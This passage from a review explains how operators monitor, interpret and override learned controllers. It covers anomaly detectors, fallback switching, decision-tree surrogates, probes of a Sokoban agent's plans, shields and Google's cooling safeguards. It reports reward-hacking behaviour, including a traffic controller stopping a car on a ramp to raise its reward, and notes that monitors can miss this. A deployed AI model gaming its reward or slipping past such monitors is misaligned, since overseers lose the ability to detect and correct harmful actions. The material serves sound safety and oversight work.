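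DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each reading, most of which may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with two, the average over a window of recent readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others in the window. This detector matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and it trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. On older tests that changed a robot's actions or body, the two detectors usually performed similarly, though DEXTER was somewhat better on one of the two robots.

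An average over ten readings can reveal correlation, probably because independent errors mostly cancel out while correlated ones tend to push the average in the same direction. The first statistic therefore detects changes in a signal's level, and the second detects changes in its shape.

Speed also limits which detectors an operator can use. In the November comparison, DEXTER took 4 to 117 milliseconds to score each step, depending on the task. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, so DEXTER would often fall behind. PEDM typically took about 0.2 milliseconds, and ACTI less than 0.002.

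### How many alarms are false?

A grid controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal decisions, it produces about three false alarms a day, or 86 in a 30-day month. If it also catches one real fault a month, only one alarm in 87 is real, or about 1%. Grid staff who check every alarm would soon learn to expect false ones.

False alarms are a much worse problem for fast controllers. One that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds makes 8.64 million a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 86,400 false alarms a day.

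For half of the grid alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm a month, a rate of about 0.01%. Confirming such a low rate would take a long time because there would be so few false alarms to count.

The detectors in the November comparison ran at much looser settings. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm, which would mean 14 false alarms a day on the grid. These loose thresholds also make the detection times look better. ACTI took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm, but a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would take only about 20.

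Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. If each normal decision has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. On the grid, that would mean a false alarm about once every nine and a half years, but the fast controller would still produce eight or nine a day. In practice, false flags are rarely independent, because an unusually hot afternoon can trigger them for hours. Waiting also delays the response. Three grid decisions span ten minutes from first to last, which is long enough for a line to overheat.

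Operators can also set the false-alarm rate for a longer period instead of for each decision. Nasvytis and colleagues chose DEXTER's CUSUM threshold so that about 1% of fault-free episodes would raise an alarm. If an episode lasted a day, that would be about one false alarm every 100 days. However, this approach detects some faults more slowly. In the November comparison, which allowed false alarms in about 5% of normal episodes, adding CUSUM to DEXTER increased its average delay from 46 steps to 132.

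### When Pensieve should hand over control

A false alarm matters less if the response is automatic and harmless. A video player, for example, can switch to a simpler, trusted fallback controller when its learned controller seems unreliable. Rotman and colleagues tested this with Pensieve as the learned controller and an older rule as the fallback, which chooses video quality based on how much video is buffered. They compared three signals for deciding when to switch.

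The first signal was unfamiliar input. For each chunk, a program calculated the average and spread of the last ten network speeds. It gave the latest pairs to a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around normal data. The program used five pairs for recordings of real networks and 30 for synthetic data, which varied more. If three chunks in a row fell outside the boundary, the player switched to the older rule.

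The other two signals were disagreement among policies and among value functions. The team trained five versions of each from different random starting weights. At each step, the program discarded the two outputs furthest from the average and added up how far the remaining three were from their own average. The player switched when this total varied too much over five steps, several times in a row.

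Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three switching versions performed equally well in familiar conditions. They used six sets of network data, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. When training and test data came from the same set, ordinary Pensieve did best. The switching versions came second because they sometimes switched unnecessarily, and the older rule came last.

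They then tested all 30 combinations in which the training and test sets differed. Ordinary Pensieve usually did worse than the older rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results, but policy disagreement was the least reliable. Its median was slightly better than the other two signals' medians, but it sometimes failed so badly that its average was worse than that of random choice.

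The team's explanation is that there may be several good ways to stream a video. Policies trained from different starting weights can learn different ones, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. A threshold high enough to keep the program from switching too often in those conditions also makes it miss disagreement that signals real trouble. The value functions don't have this problem because they all predict rewards for the same policy.

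Unfamiliar input was the safest signal, with the best average and worst-case results. Disagreement between value functions produced the best single result, probably because it let Pensieve stay in control in unfamiliar conditions when the forecasts agreed. Training took about four hours for each value function and about eight for each policy, but less than eight seconds for the input detector.

The same approach can work with more complicated inputs if a program first compresses them. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strength of 22 magnets. A neural network reduces 16,000 measurements of the beam to three numbers, and a supervisor calculates their Mahalanobis distance from normal. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the supervisor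 hands control to a slower method that adjusts the magnets by trial and error. The distance was normally about 2 to 4, and it rose to about 5 or 6 when the researchers gradually moved one magnet by up to a metre, although the network had no direct measurement of the magnet's position. Because these ranges are close together, a threshold set too low would hand over control unnecessarily, and one set too high would leave the learned controller in charge of a deteriorating beam.

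### Deoxys in Microsoft's cloud

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but Microsoft has used a switching rule in live operation. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides what to do when a computer in the company's cloud stops responding. It can restart the computer or move its virtual machines (the simulated computers that customers rent) to another physical computer. Deoxys learned from records of past failures and uses signals such as error codes, network status and the number of virtual machines affected.

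For each failure, it estimates the difference in downtime between the two actions and gives a confidence interval. If the estimated difference is less than 1 unit and the interval is more than 15 units wide, an older hand-written policy decides instead. (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit.) The older policy therefore takes over only when the estimate is uncertain and neither action looks clearly better, which happened in about 2.3% of requests.

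A separate A/B test compared groups with and without this rule. Downtime was similar, but virtual machines had 18.1% fewer interruptions with the rule. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that changes so few decisions. It may be because a wrong action can lead to repeated failures on the same computer, but chance could also have played a part. In a test as large as the main trial of Deoxys, which covered 802 failures, the rule would have applied to only about 18. The main trial found 53% less downtime and 49.5% fewer interruptions than under the older policy, but those figures are for the whole system, not the switching rule alone.

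Deoxys also has a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If a computer has failed more than ten times in ten days, the system moves its virtual machines regardless of what the model recommends, and engineers investigate. About 8% of requests triggered this check, and in 13% of those the model had recommended a restart. Zhang and colleagues found that over 96% of the computers in those cases were at risk of uncorrectable errors if restarted. Counting repeated failures can therefore show that a controller's actions aren't working even when its inputs look familiar and its confidence is high.

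### Why a wrong objective raises no alarm

Anomaly detectors measure how unfamiliar conditions are, not how well the controller is performing. Aurora worked well on links far faster than any it had trained on, so an input detector might have raised a false alarm. Missing a real problem is more dangerous, and a detector will do so when a controller with a bad objective causes harm in the same conditions it trained in.

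A detector for unfamiliar conditions can miss bad behavior that the controller has already learned, such as the traffic controller's habit of stopping a car on the ramp. Engineers usually fit the detector to records of the finished controller at work, and the car stops on the ramp in those records too. The inputs are familiar, the other cars respond as predicted, and several value functions could all correctly predict a high reward. A recommender can also harm its users slowly without any single day looking unusual.

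Monitoring the reward helps only if the reward measures what people want. None of the fifteen detectors in the November comparison takes the reward as input, so when Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward, every score stayed the same. A CUSUM detector that did use the reward detected the larger changes, with an AUROC of up to 0.96. But the traffic controller stopped the car because doing so raised its reward. To detect that problem, an operator would need a separate measure, such as each car's journey time.

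## Can people work out why a controller acts as it does?

To find a bad habit that a controller learned in training, engineers may have to examine the policy itself. They have complete access to it, but even Aurora's tiny network has about 1,500 weights, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "slow down when delay rises".

Engineers can train a simpler model to copy the controller and read the copy instead. They can also measure how much each input affects the controller's actions, or look for meaningful information inside the network.

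### How VIPER turns a policy into a decision tree

A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the controller. It is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. For a video player, one path through the tree might end in requesting the lowest quality if the buffer holds less than 5 seconds and the last download was slow.

The obvious way to build a tree is to train it to match recordings of the network's actions, but this lets errors build up. The tree will sometimes make a small mistake that leads to a state the network would have avoided. The recordings contain no examples from that state, so the tree is likely to make another mistake.

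VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoids this by collecting examples from the states that the tree itself reaches:

1. Run the network and record its action in each state.
2. Train a tree on a sample of these records, choosing more often the states where a mistake would be costly.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
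4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, draw a new sample and train a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

The chance of choosing a state in steps 2 and 4 is proportional to this weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(*s*) is the total reward the network should earn from state *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first and then follows its usual policy. The weight is therefore how much reward the network would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state.

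Suppose a grid controller's expected reward is 100. On a quiet night, even the worst action would leave it with 99, so the weight is 1. When a line is close to its limit, the worst action would leave it with 20, so the weight is 80. If 0.5% of the records come from such moments, those records will make up about 29% of the sample.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, using a few numbers to describe the ball and paddle. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) matched the network's perfect score. An older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes, probably because it used many of them for states where the choice hardly matters. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees than VIPER's can perform equally well.

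Some policies don't fit into a small tree. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which nobody could read, and it still earned 4% less reward than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the original policy badly also performs badly.

A small tree is much easier to verify than a network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. A verifier then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers corrected the tree by adding one question, and the verifier proved that the new tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, but the team could not tell whether it made others. The proof covers only the tree, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has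 to run the tree instead of the network.

### Why 99% agreement can be misleading

Engineers often judge a surrogate by how frequently it chooses the same action as the controller. If a grid controller makes 288 decisions a day, a surrogate that matches it 99% of the time would choose differently about three times a day. If serious overloads make up 0.5% of the records, a surrogate could choose the wrong action in every one of them and still agree with the controller 99.5% of the time.

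Bastani and colleagues constructed a case in which, of two copies of the best policy, the one that agrees with it more often earns less reward. A controller starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is down a side passage near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The best policy goes left and turns into the passage. A copy that always goes left makes only one mistake, so in a 99-step task it agrees with the best policy about 99% of the time, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

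VIPER's weights reduce this problem but can't remove it. They usually come from the network's estimates of future reward, so if the network doesn't predict that an overload will reduce that reward, VIPER will give overloads little weight. A state that never occurs during recording gets no weight. Engineers can partly check for these gaps by measuring agreement separately in dangerous conditions, such as whenever a line is above 95% of its capacity. They can also run the surrogate in a simulator to see whether it earns as much reward as the controller.

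### The bitrates that Pensieve avoided

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied VIPER's approach to learned network controllers in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*. Their tool, Metis, first produced decision trees for Pensieve with up to 1,000 leaves, or final decisions. Pruning a tree to 200 leaves lowered viewing quality by less than 0.6%. A person can follow any single decision through a tree of that size, but would struggle to keep the whole policy in mind.

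The first questions in the tree were about the bitrate of the previous chunk, which older streaming algorithms don't check first. Meng and colleagues therefore rebuilt Pensieve's network to feed this input directly into its final layer. After retraining, viewing quality was 5.1% higher on test data. This improvement is better evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone, because the team used the explanation to choose the change.

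They also noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. Both are in the middle of the range, so slow or fast connections couldn't explain why it avoided them. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, and three older algorithms settled on it. Pensieve chose it for only 0.4% of chunks and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The team suspects that the other four bitrates earned fairly good rewards early in training, so Pensieve kept reinforcing those and abandoned these two.

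To fix this, they trained a new tree on extra examples of the missing bitrates, so that each made up about 1% of the data. Viewing quality with the new tree was about 1% higher than with the original network on average, and 4% higher at the 75th percentile on recordings of mobile networks. This gain was small, but producing a tree took less than 40 seconds, while retraining the network could take days and might not solve the problem.

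A simple count of Pensieve's choices shows the missing bitrates, and other researchers had already reported the problem, so finding it did not require a tree. The tree reproduced the fault and gave the engineers an easy way to correct it. REGUARD's readable rules also correct a controller, but they describe when to overrule it, not how it normally makes decisions.

A surrogate can also use formulas. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, trained a controller in the same way as Aurora, then had a program search for short formulas that matched its actions. This produced a small tree of rules that engineers can follow. For example, the sender speeds up if delay is steady and nearly all packets arrive, but speeds up more gently if delay starts to climb. The tree also records whether the sender is recovering from congestion.

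On an emulated 30-megabit link with random packet loss, these rules averaged 28.4 megabits per second, compared with 27.6 for Aurora, and ran in 23 microseconds instead of 864. On a link whose capacity kept changing, though, they tracked the changes less closely than Aurora. These differences don't matter much if the rules replace Aurora. But the rules can only perform better or worse than Aurora by acting differently, so they don't describe it exactly.

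### Nvidia's decision trees for network cards

When a decision tree replaces the neural network, any explanation of the tree applies to the controller that is running. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Nvidia did this for speed. A network card in a data centre has about 2 microseconds to adjust its sending rate, but the learned controller took 450 microseconds even after compression. Replacing its memory with a short list of recent readings reduced this to 17 microseconds, and copying the result into decision trees reduced it to 0.9.

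The team found that a single tree small enough for the card's memory did not perform well, so they used boosted trees, a series of small trees in which each one corrects the error left by those before it. The final controller adds up the outputs of up to ten trees, each with up to four levels of questions.

They ran it on network cards in a live cluster of 64 computers with standard test traffic. In every test for which they reported packet loss, including some on a smaller cluster, it lost no more packets than two hand-written methods, and often far fewer.

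A tree with four levels has at most 16 outcomes, which an engineer can read in a minute. Ten such trees have up to 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of outcomes, although many can't occur. The team therefore explained the controller by experiment, feeding it nine artificial combinations of past and present conditions and recording the number by which it multiplied the sending rate.

| Previous condition | Now underused | Now on target | Now congested |
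|---|---|---|---|
| Underused | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

In most of the table, the controller behaves as expected, speeding up on an underused link and slowing down on a congested one. But it also slows down by 8% when an underused link has just reached its target. Fuhrer and colleagues suggest that it has learned to anticipate that its own and other senders' traffic will keep growing briefly. The numbers fit that interpretation but don't prove it. A test of nine inputs is also too small to reveal strange behaviour in rare conditions.

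### Looking for shortcuts with Trustee

A model can do well in tests by relying on a shortcut, an accidental feature of its training data. Suppose all the attacks in a set of network recordings came from the same computer. A model could learn to recognise that computer and would appear excellent at detecting attacks. The CoinRun agent had a similar problem, because going right had always led to the coin in training.

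In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a tool they built to expose such shortcuts. It produces a decision tree from almost any learned model, though they designed it for models that classify network traffic and don't control anything. Different samples of data can lead to different trees, so Trustee creates several and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. A specialist then checks the main branches for questions that should be irrelevant to the task.

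*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, January 2025) describes how the same researchers used the tool to examine nine models from eight published papers. The published test scores were nearly perfect, but the team judged that none of the models could be trusted to work in new settings. The models relied on shortcuts or accidental correlations, or failed on unfamiliar data, and in every case the team traced the cause to the training data. Pensieve was one of the nine, and most of the others were classifiers.

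The team chose the papers informally, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. It does show that a high test score is weak evidence when the test data come from the same source as the training data. A clean result from Trustee would also be weak evidence. Jacobs and colleagues point out that one shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but a model may be unsound even if Trustee finds none.

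### What importance maps show

An importance map, also called a saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. For a controller that takes a list of numbers, the equivalent is a score for each number.

Such a map shows that the output depends on part of the input, but people often take it to show what the network is trying to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on importance maps in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty were proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but the papers backed up only three with further experiments.

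The team then tested three explanations of their own. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks, and can open a tunnel that lets the ball through to the top. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. But the tunnel became less prominent on the map when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, and more prominent when they shifted them to the right. The highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

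The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent played worse by different amounts but the maps hardly changed, so they did not show how the score affected the agent. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its importance, although enemies had seemed to light up when they came close. Moving the enemies made almost no difference.

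These experiments cover two games and one type of agent, and they don't show that the other 43 published claims are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using importance maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations by changing the situation itself. Blurring pixels creates images the game could never produce, just as changing a controller's inputs one at a time can create impossible readings.

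Metis produces importance scores that its developers did test. For RouteNet, a learned system that helps choose routes for traffic across a network, Metis gives each link on each route a score between 0 and 1 by searching for the few links that matter most to RouteNet's decisions. Avoiding a link with a high score should slow traffic more than avoiding one with a low score. Meng and colleagues checked this on 750 pairs of alternative routes. The scores correctly predicted the slower alternative in 72% of cases, and another 19% were near misses. An engineer who has to move traffic off a link could use these scores to choose between detours.

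### Reading an agent's planned moves

Trees and importance maps relate a controller's inputs to its actions. Researchers can also look inside the network for information about what the controller will do later. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Success seems to require planning, but the agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game in which to try out moves. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had found that agents of this type do better with extra time to compute. That looks like planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

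Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

The agent's network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square on the board and updates them three times before each move. The researchers guessed that these numbers might contain the answers to two questions about each square:

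- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The team found the correct answers by letting each game finish, then trained probes to predict them from the network's activations at earlier moments. A probe calculates a score for each answer *k*:

score_k = w_k · g

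Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and *w*_k is a list of 32 learned weights for that answer. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Each probe had only 160 weights, probably too few to solve the puzzle itself.

The team trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board alone, so the network must have computed much of the information. Giving a probe the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

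When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they could see routes forming, often before the agent had moved. Some routes grew forward from boxes, others backward from targets, and several could grow at once. In one puzzle, the first route would have pushed a box into a corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. A few updates later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. When the team made the agent wait for five moves, which allowed 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions became more accurate.

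### Changing the plan

An accurate probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the activations while the agent was playing:

g_new = g + w_k

Adding the weights for "left", for example, should make the network act as though it had planned to go left.

The researchers designed 25 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 puzzles of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route.

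Any change to a network's activations might disturb its behaviour, so the team also tried random weights of a similar size. The table shows the average success rates over five sets of weights.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
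| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is clearest in the third layer, especially for boxes, where random changes almost never worked. It is weaker for boxes in the first layer, where probe weights succeeded 56.2% of the time and random weights succeeded 31.5% of the time. The results for random weights varied by about 14 percentage points between sets.

The team also examined versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million steps of training. Those in which the probes worked well tended to be the ones that solved more puzzles when given extra time. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the agent makes plans and acts on them.

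The method worked partly because the researchers guessed correctly what to look for. Sokoban has obvious squares and directions, and the network's layout matched the board. Even then, the decoded plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary signs of it in another game, but left open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

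### Learning new concepts from AlphaZero

Ideas that people don't already have are harder to find in a network. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for them in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal activations and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied the positions and then got better at solving others based on the same concepts.

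The study had only four players, but it suggests that experts can learn from a network even if nobody can put its ideas into words. A grid engineer might similarly study situations in which a controller took an unexpected action that turned out well. Chess players can check an unfamiliar idea by playing it out, but an engineer would need a simulator accurate enough to show whether the action was good or had exploited a flaw in the model.

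### From games to grids and warehouses

Of these methods, decision trees have come closest to everyday use. Nvidia's trees ran on real network cards, but with test traffic. Metis and Trustee analysed published models using recorded or laboratory data. The studies of planned moves and importance maps used games. None of these studies examined a controller for a power grid or a warehouse.

Engineers could adapt the Sokoban method to a grid controller. They could use the controller's records to train a probe that predicts from its activations whether it will open a particular line within the next hour. An operator could then see a planned switching action before it happened. The engineers could also change the activations in a simulator to check whether the controller relied on that information. For a warehouse controller, a probe could predict whether it will place an unusually large order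 next week.

Such a probe might not find a plan, because a controller that only reacts to its last few readings may not compute its next action until it needs it. Even a real plan could soon be out of date, since grids and warehouses face storms and sudden changes in demand, while everything in Sokoban is visible and predictable. A probe trained on ordinary days may also fail during an emergency, when operators would most want to know what the controller will do next.

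The operator would also need access to the network's activations, which a supplier may not provide. Without that access, the operator could still build a decision tree from recorded inputs and actions. But VIPER also requires the actions the controller would have taken in the new states reached when the tree is in control, so the supplier would have to provide at least a copy of the controller that the operator can run in a simulator.

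## What can stop or correct a bad action in time?

Knowing that a grid controller is about to open the wrong line helps only if something can stop it. Many learned controllers act too fast for a person to approve each decision, so engineers usually build the stopping mechanism into the equipment.

### Checking each action first

A shield is a separate program that sits between the controller and the equipment. It predicts the result of each proposed action, then either lets the action through or replaces it. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses this test:

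max ρ(f(s, a)) ≤ ρ_max

Here *s* is the current state of the grid, *a* is the proposed action, and *f* is a simulator that predicts the next state. ρ is each line's loading as a fraction of its thermal limit, "max" selects the most heavily loaded line, and ρ_max is the highest loading allowed, typically 1.

Suppose the controller proposes to disconnect line A. The simulator predicts that this would load a neighbouring line to 1.04, so the shield rejects the action and tries others. Disconnecting line B would give a maximum loading of 0.98, which is acceptable, so the shield sends that command even if another action would be better.

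Malik describes two ways of choosing the replacement. The shield can pick the safe action that differs least from the proposal, or it can do nothing to the grid. But doing nothing is not always safe. If a storm has just cut one line and overloaded another, the overload stays in place. Sometimes no available action will pass the test.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, uses two controllers. One performs well but is too complicated to trust fully, and the other is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A monitor switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

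The switching point therefore has to be well inside the limit. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C, the fallback controller needs ten minutes to bring in extra cooling, and the room can warm by up to 0.3°C a minute. The room could warm by 3°C before the extra cooling takes effect, so the monitor must switch to the fallback controller before the room reaches 24°C. If it waits until 26°C, the room may exceed the limit before the cooling takes effect.

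Below the switching point, the learned controller can take any action. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) applied this principle in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* to a small four-rotor drone that learned by trial and error to follow a vertical path near the ground. They calculated its safe region by assuming that unknown forces, such as wind, would always push in the worst direction. The drone never crashed while learning, even though the safety calculation treated it as a single point.

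Engineers have to choose how strong a disturbance to allow for. Assuming a very strong one shrinks the safe region and leaves the learned controller little freedom, but the guarantee may fail if the assumed disturbance is too weak. Fisac and colleagues therefore also compared the drone's motion with the model's predictions and made it retreat when the two stopped matching. The retreat kept the drone out of danger when they turned on a fan it had never encountered. Without the comparison, the fan could drive the drone into the ground despite the safety controller.

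A proof about switching may also cover less than an operator needs. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that its switching rule will bring a system to its goal whenever the fallback controller could do so alone. The learned controller stays in charge when its forecast of future reward reaches a new high. Otherwise, it acts only with a probability that shrinks over time. The forecast can't keep reaching new highs forever, so the fallback controller eventually takes over for good. If the probability starts at 100% and shrinks by 1% with each decision, it falls below 1% within 500 decisions, or less than two days on a grid. The guarantee suits a robot that has to reach a particular place and stop, but a power grid has no such end point. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within its limits along the way.

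### Slowing down near a limit

A control barrier function, *h*, measures how far a system is from danger. It is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may only take actions that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. For a power line, *h* could be 1 minus the loading. If α is 0.1 per minute and the loading is 0.90, then *h* is 0.10 and the loading may rise by at most 0.01 a minute. At a loading of 0.99, it may rise by only 0.001 a minute. The permitted rise shrinks to zero at the limit, so a line that starts below the limit stays below it as long as the line meets the condition. If an outage pushes the loading above 1, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires the loading to fall.

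A program can enforce the condition by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. This works well for generator output, which changes gradually. Opening a line changes loadings all at once, so engineers need a version of the condition for separate steps, such as a rule that each decision may use at most half the remaining margin. If the loading is 0.90, the next loading could be at most 0.95. The rule would reject an action leading to 0.98, which the simple shield would accept.

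Finding an *h* for which a permitted action always exists is difficult. If rising demand can add 0.02 a minute to a line's loading and the generators can take away only 0.01, no action will satisfy the condition near the limit. Bolychev and colleagues note that barrier functions are often hard to calculate.

### A shield on a simulated power grid

Malik tested a shield in Grid2Op on a small 14-bus grid. Each run lasted up to 200 steps, or about 17 simulated hours. In 30 ordinary runs, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164.3 steps without the shield and 187.6 with it. Malik then ran 20 tests in which the grid lost a line.

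| Controller | Average steps, ordinary runs | Average steps, outage tests | Average peak loading, outage tests | Blocked actions per outage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | Not reported | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

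In the two-level controller, a learned policy picks a broad change to the grid's layout from a preset list, and a second program checks the change and carries it out.

The shield tripled average survival after an outage, which is a large effect even with only 20 tests. The gain of 23 steps in ordinary runs is less certain because Malik reports averages but not how much the runs varied.

The two-level controller's perfect survival is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the controller could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. When a grid has just lost one line, disconnecting a second will often make matters worse, so a controller that never acted, which Malik did not test, might have done equally well.

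### Why the shield's guarantee is weaker than it sounds

Malik's results don't support the paper's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", meaning that it holds at every step however good or bad the learned policy is. With the shield, the ordinary learned controller's peak loading averaged 1.14 after an outage, well above the limit. Shielded runs with random actions lasted only 102 steps on average, so survival depended on the policy. Even in ordinary conditions, the shielded controller fell short of 200 steps by an average of 12.4, or 372 steps over 30 runs, so at least two runs must have ended early.

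One reason is that the shield predicts only one step ahead. Suppose it accepts an action that loads a line to 0.98, and rising demand then adds 0.02 at each step. The line reaches 1.00 after five minutes and 1.02 after ten. By the time the shield predicts the overload, there may be no action left that prevents it. Malik acknowledges this limitation and suggests predicting several steps ahead. A Simplex monitor avoids the problem if engineers have calculated its safe region correctly, because it switches while recovery is still possible.

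The shield also depends on an accurate simulator. Malik's shield made its predictions with the test environment's own model, an advantage that no real operator has. If a model's predictions could be too low by 0.05, an action predicted to give 0.98 might give 1.03. To allow for that error, the operator would have to lower the limit to 0.95, and the shield would block more actions, including some harmless ones.

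Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. All four versions, including one with no shield, survived the full 200 steps, so this test provides no evidence that the shield prevented failures. The runs were also short compared with full tasks in the RL2Grid benchmark, which last a month. Learned agents often failed well before the end of those tasks.

### Google's eight safeguards

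Google has used several such protections together in working data centres. From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied by hand. Staff found this took too much effort, so Google built a version that applied its own settings. This version read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

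| Possible problem | Google's safeguard |
|---|---|
| The system is unsure about an action | It estimates its uncertainty and discards actions with low confidence |
| An action would break a limit | The cloud software checks the action, then the local control system checks it again |
| The cloud software loses touch with the plant | The two stay in constant communication |
| The plant drifts out of bounds | Software continuously monitors the safety constraints |
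| The system breaks a constraint | Control automatically moves to a neutral state |
| A handover disturbs the plant | The transfer is gradual |
| The plant has to run without AI | The older rules remain available on site |
| An operator disagrees with the system | The operator can override it at any time |

At launch, each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than before AI control, and nine months later it took about 30% less. Because Google compared these figures with an earlier period, changes in the weather or the equipment may explain some of the improvement. Google had also restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report that the system operated safely but don't say how often each safeguard was needed, so it is unclear which safeguards mattered most.

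### Learned cooling since 2018

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains in more detail how such a system works. It describes later trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to it.

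Every five minutes, their controller considers about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predict what each would do to energy use and to readings such as water temperature. The controller discards any combination that fails this test:

average prediction + α × disagreement ≤ limit

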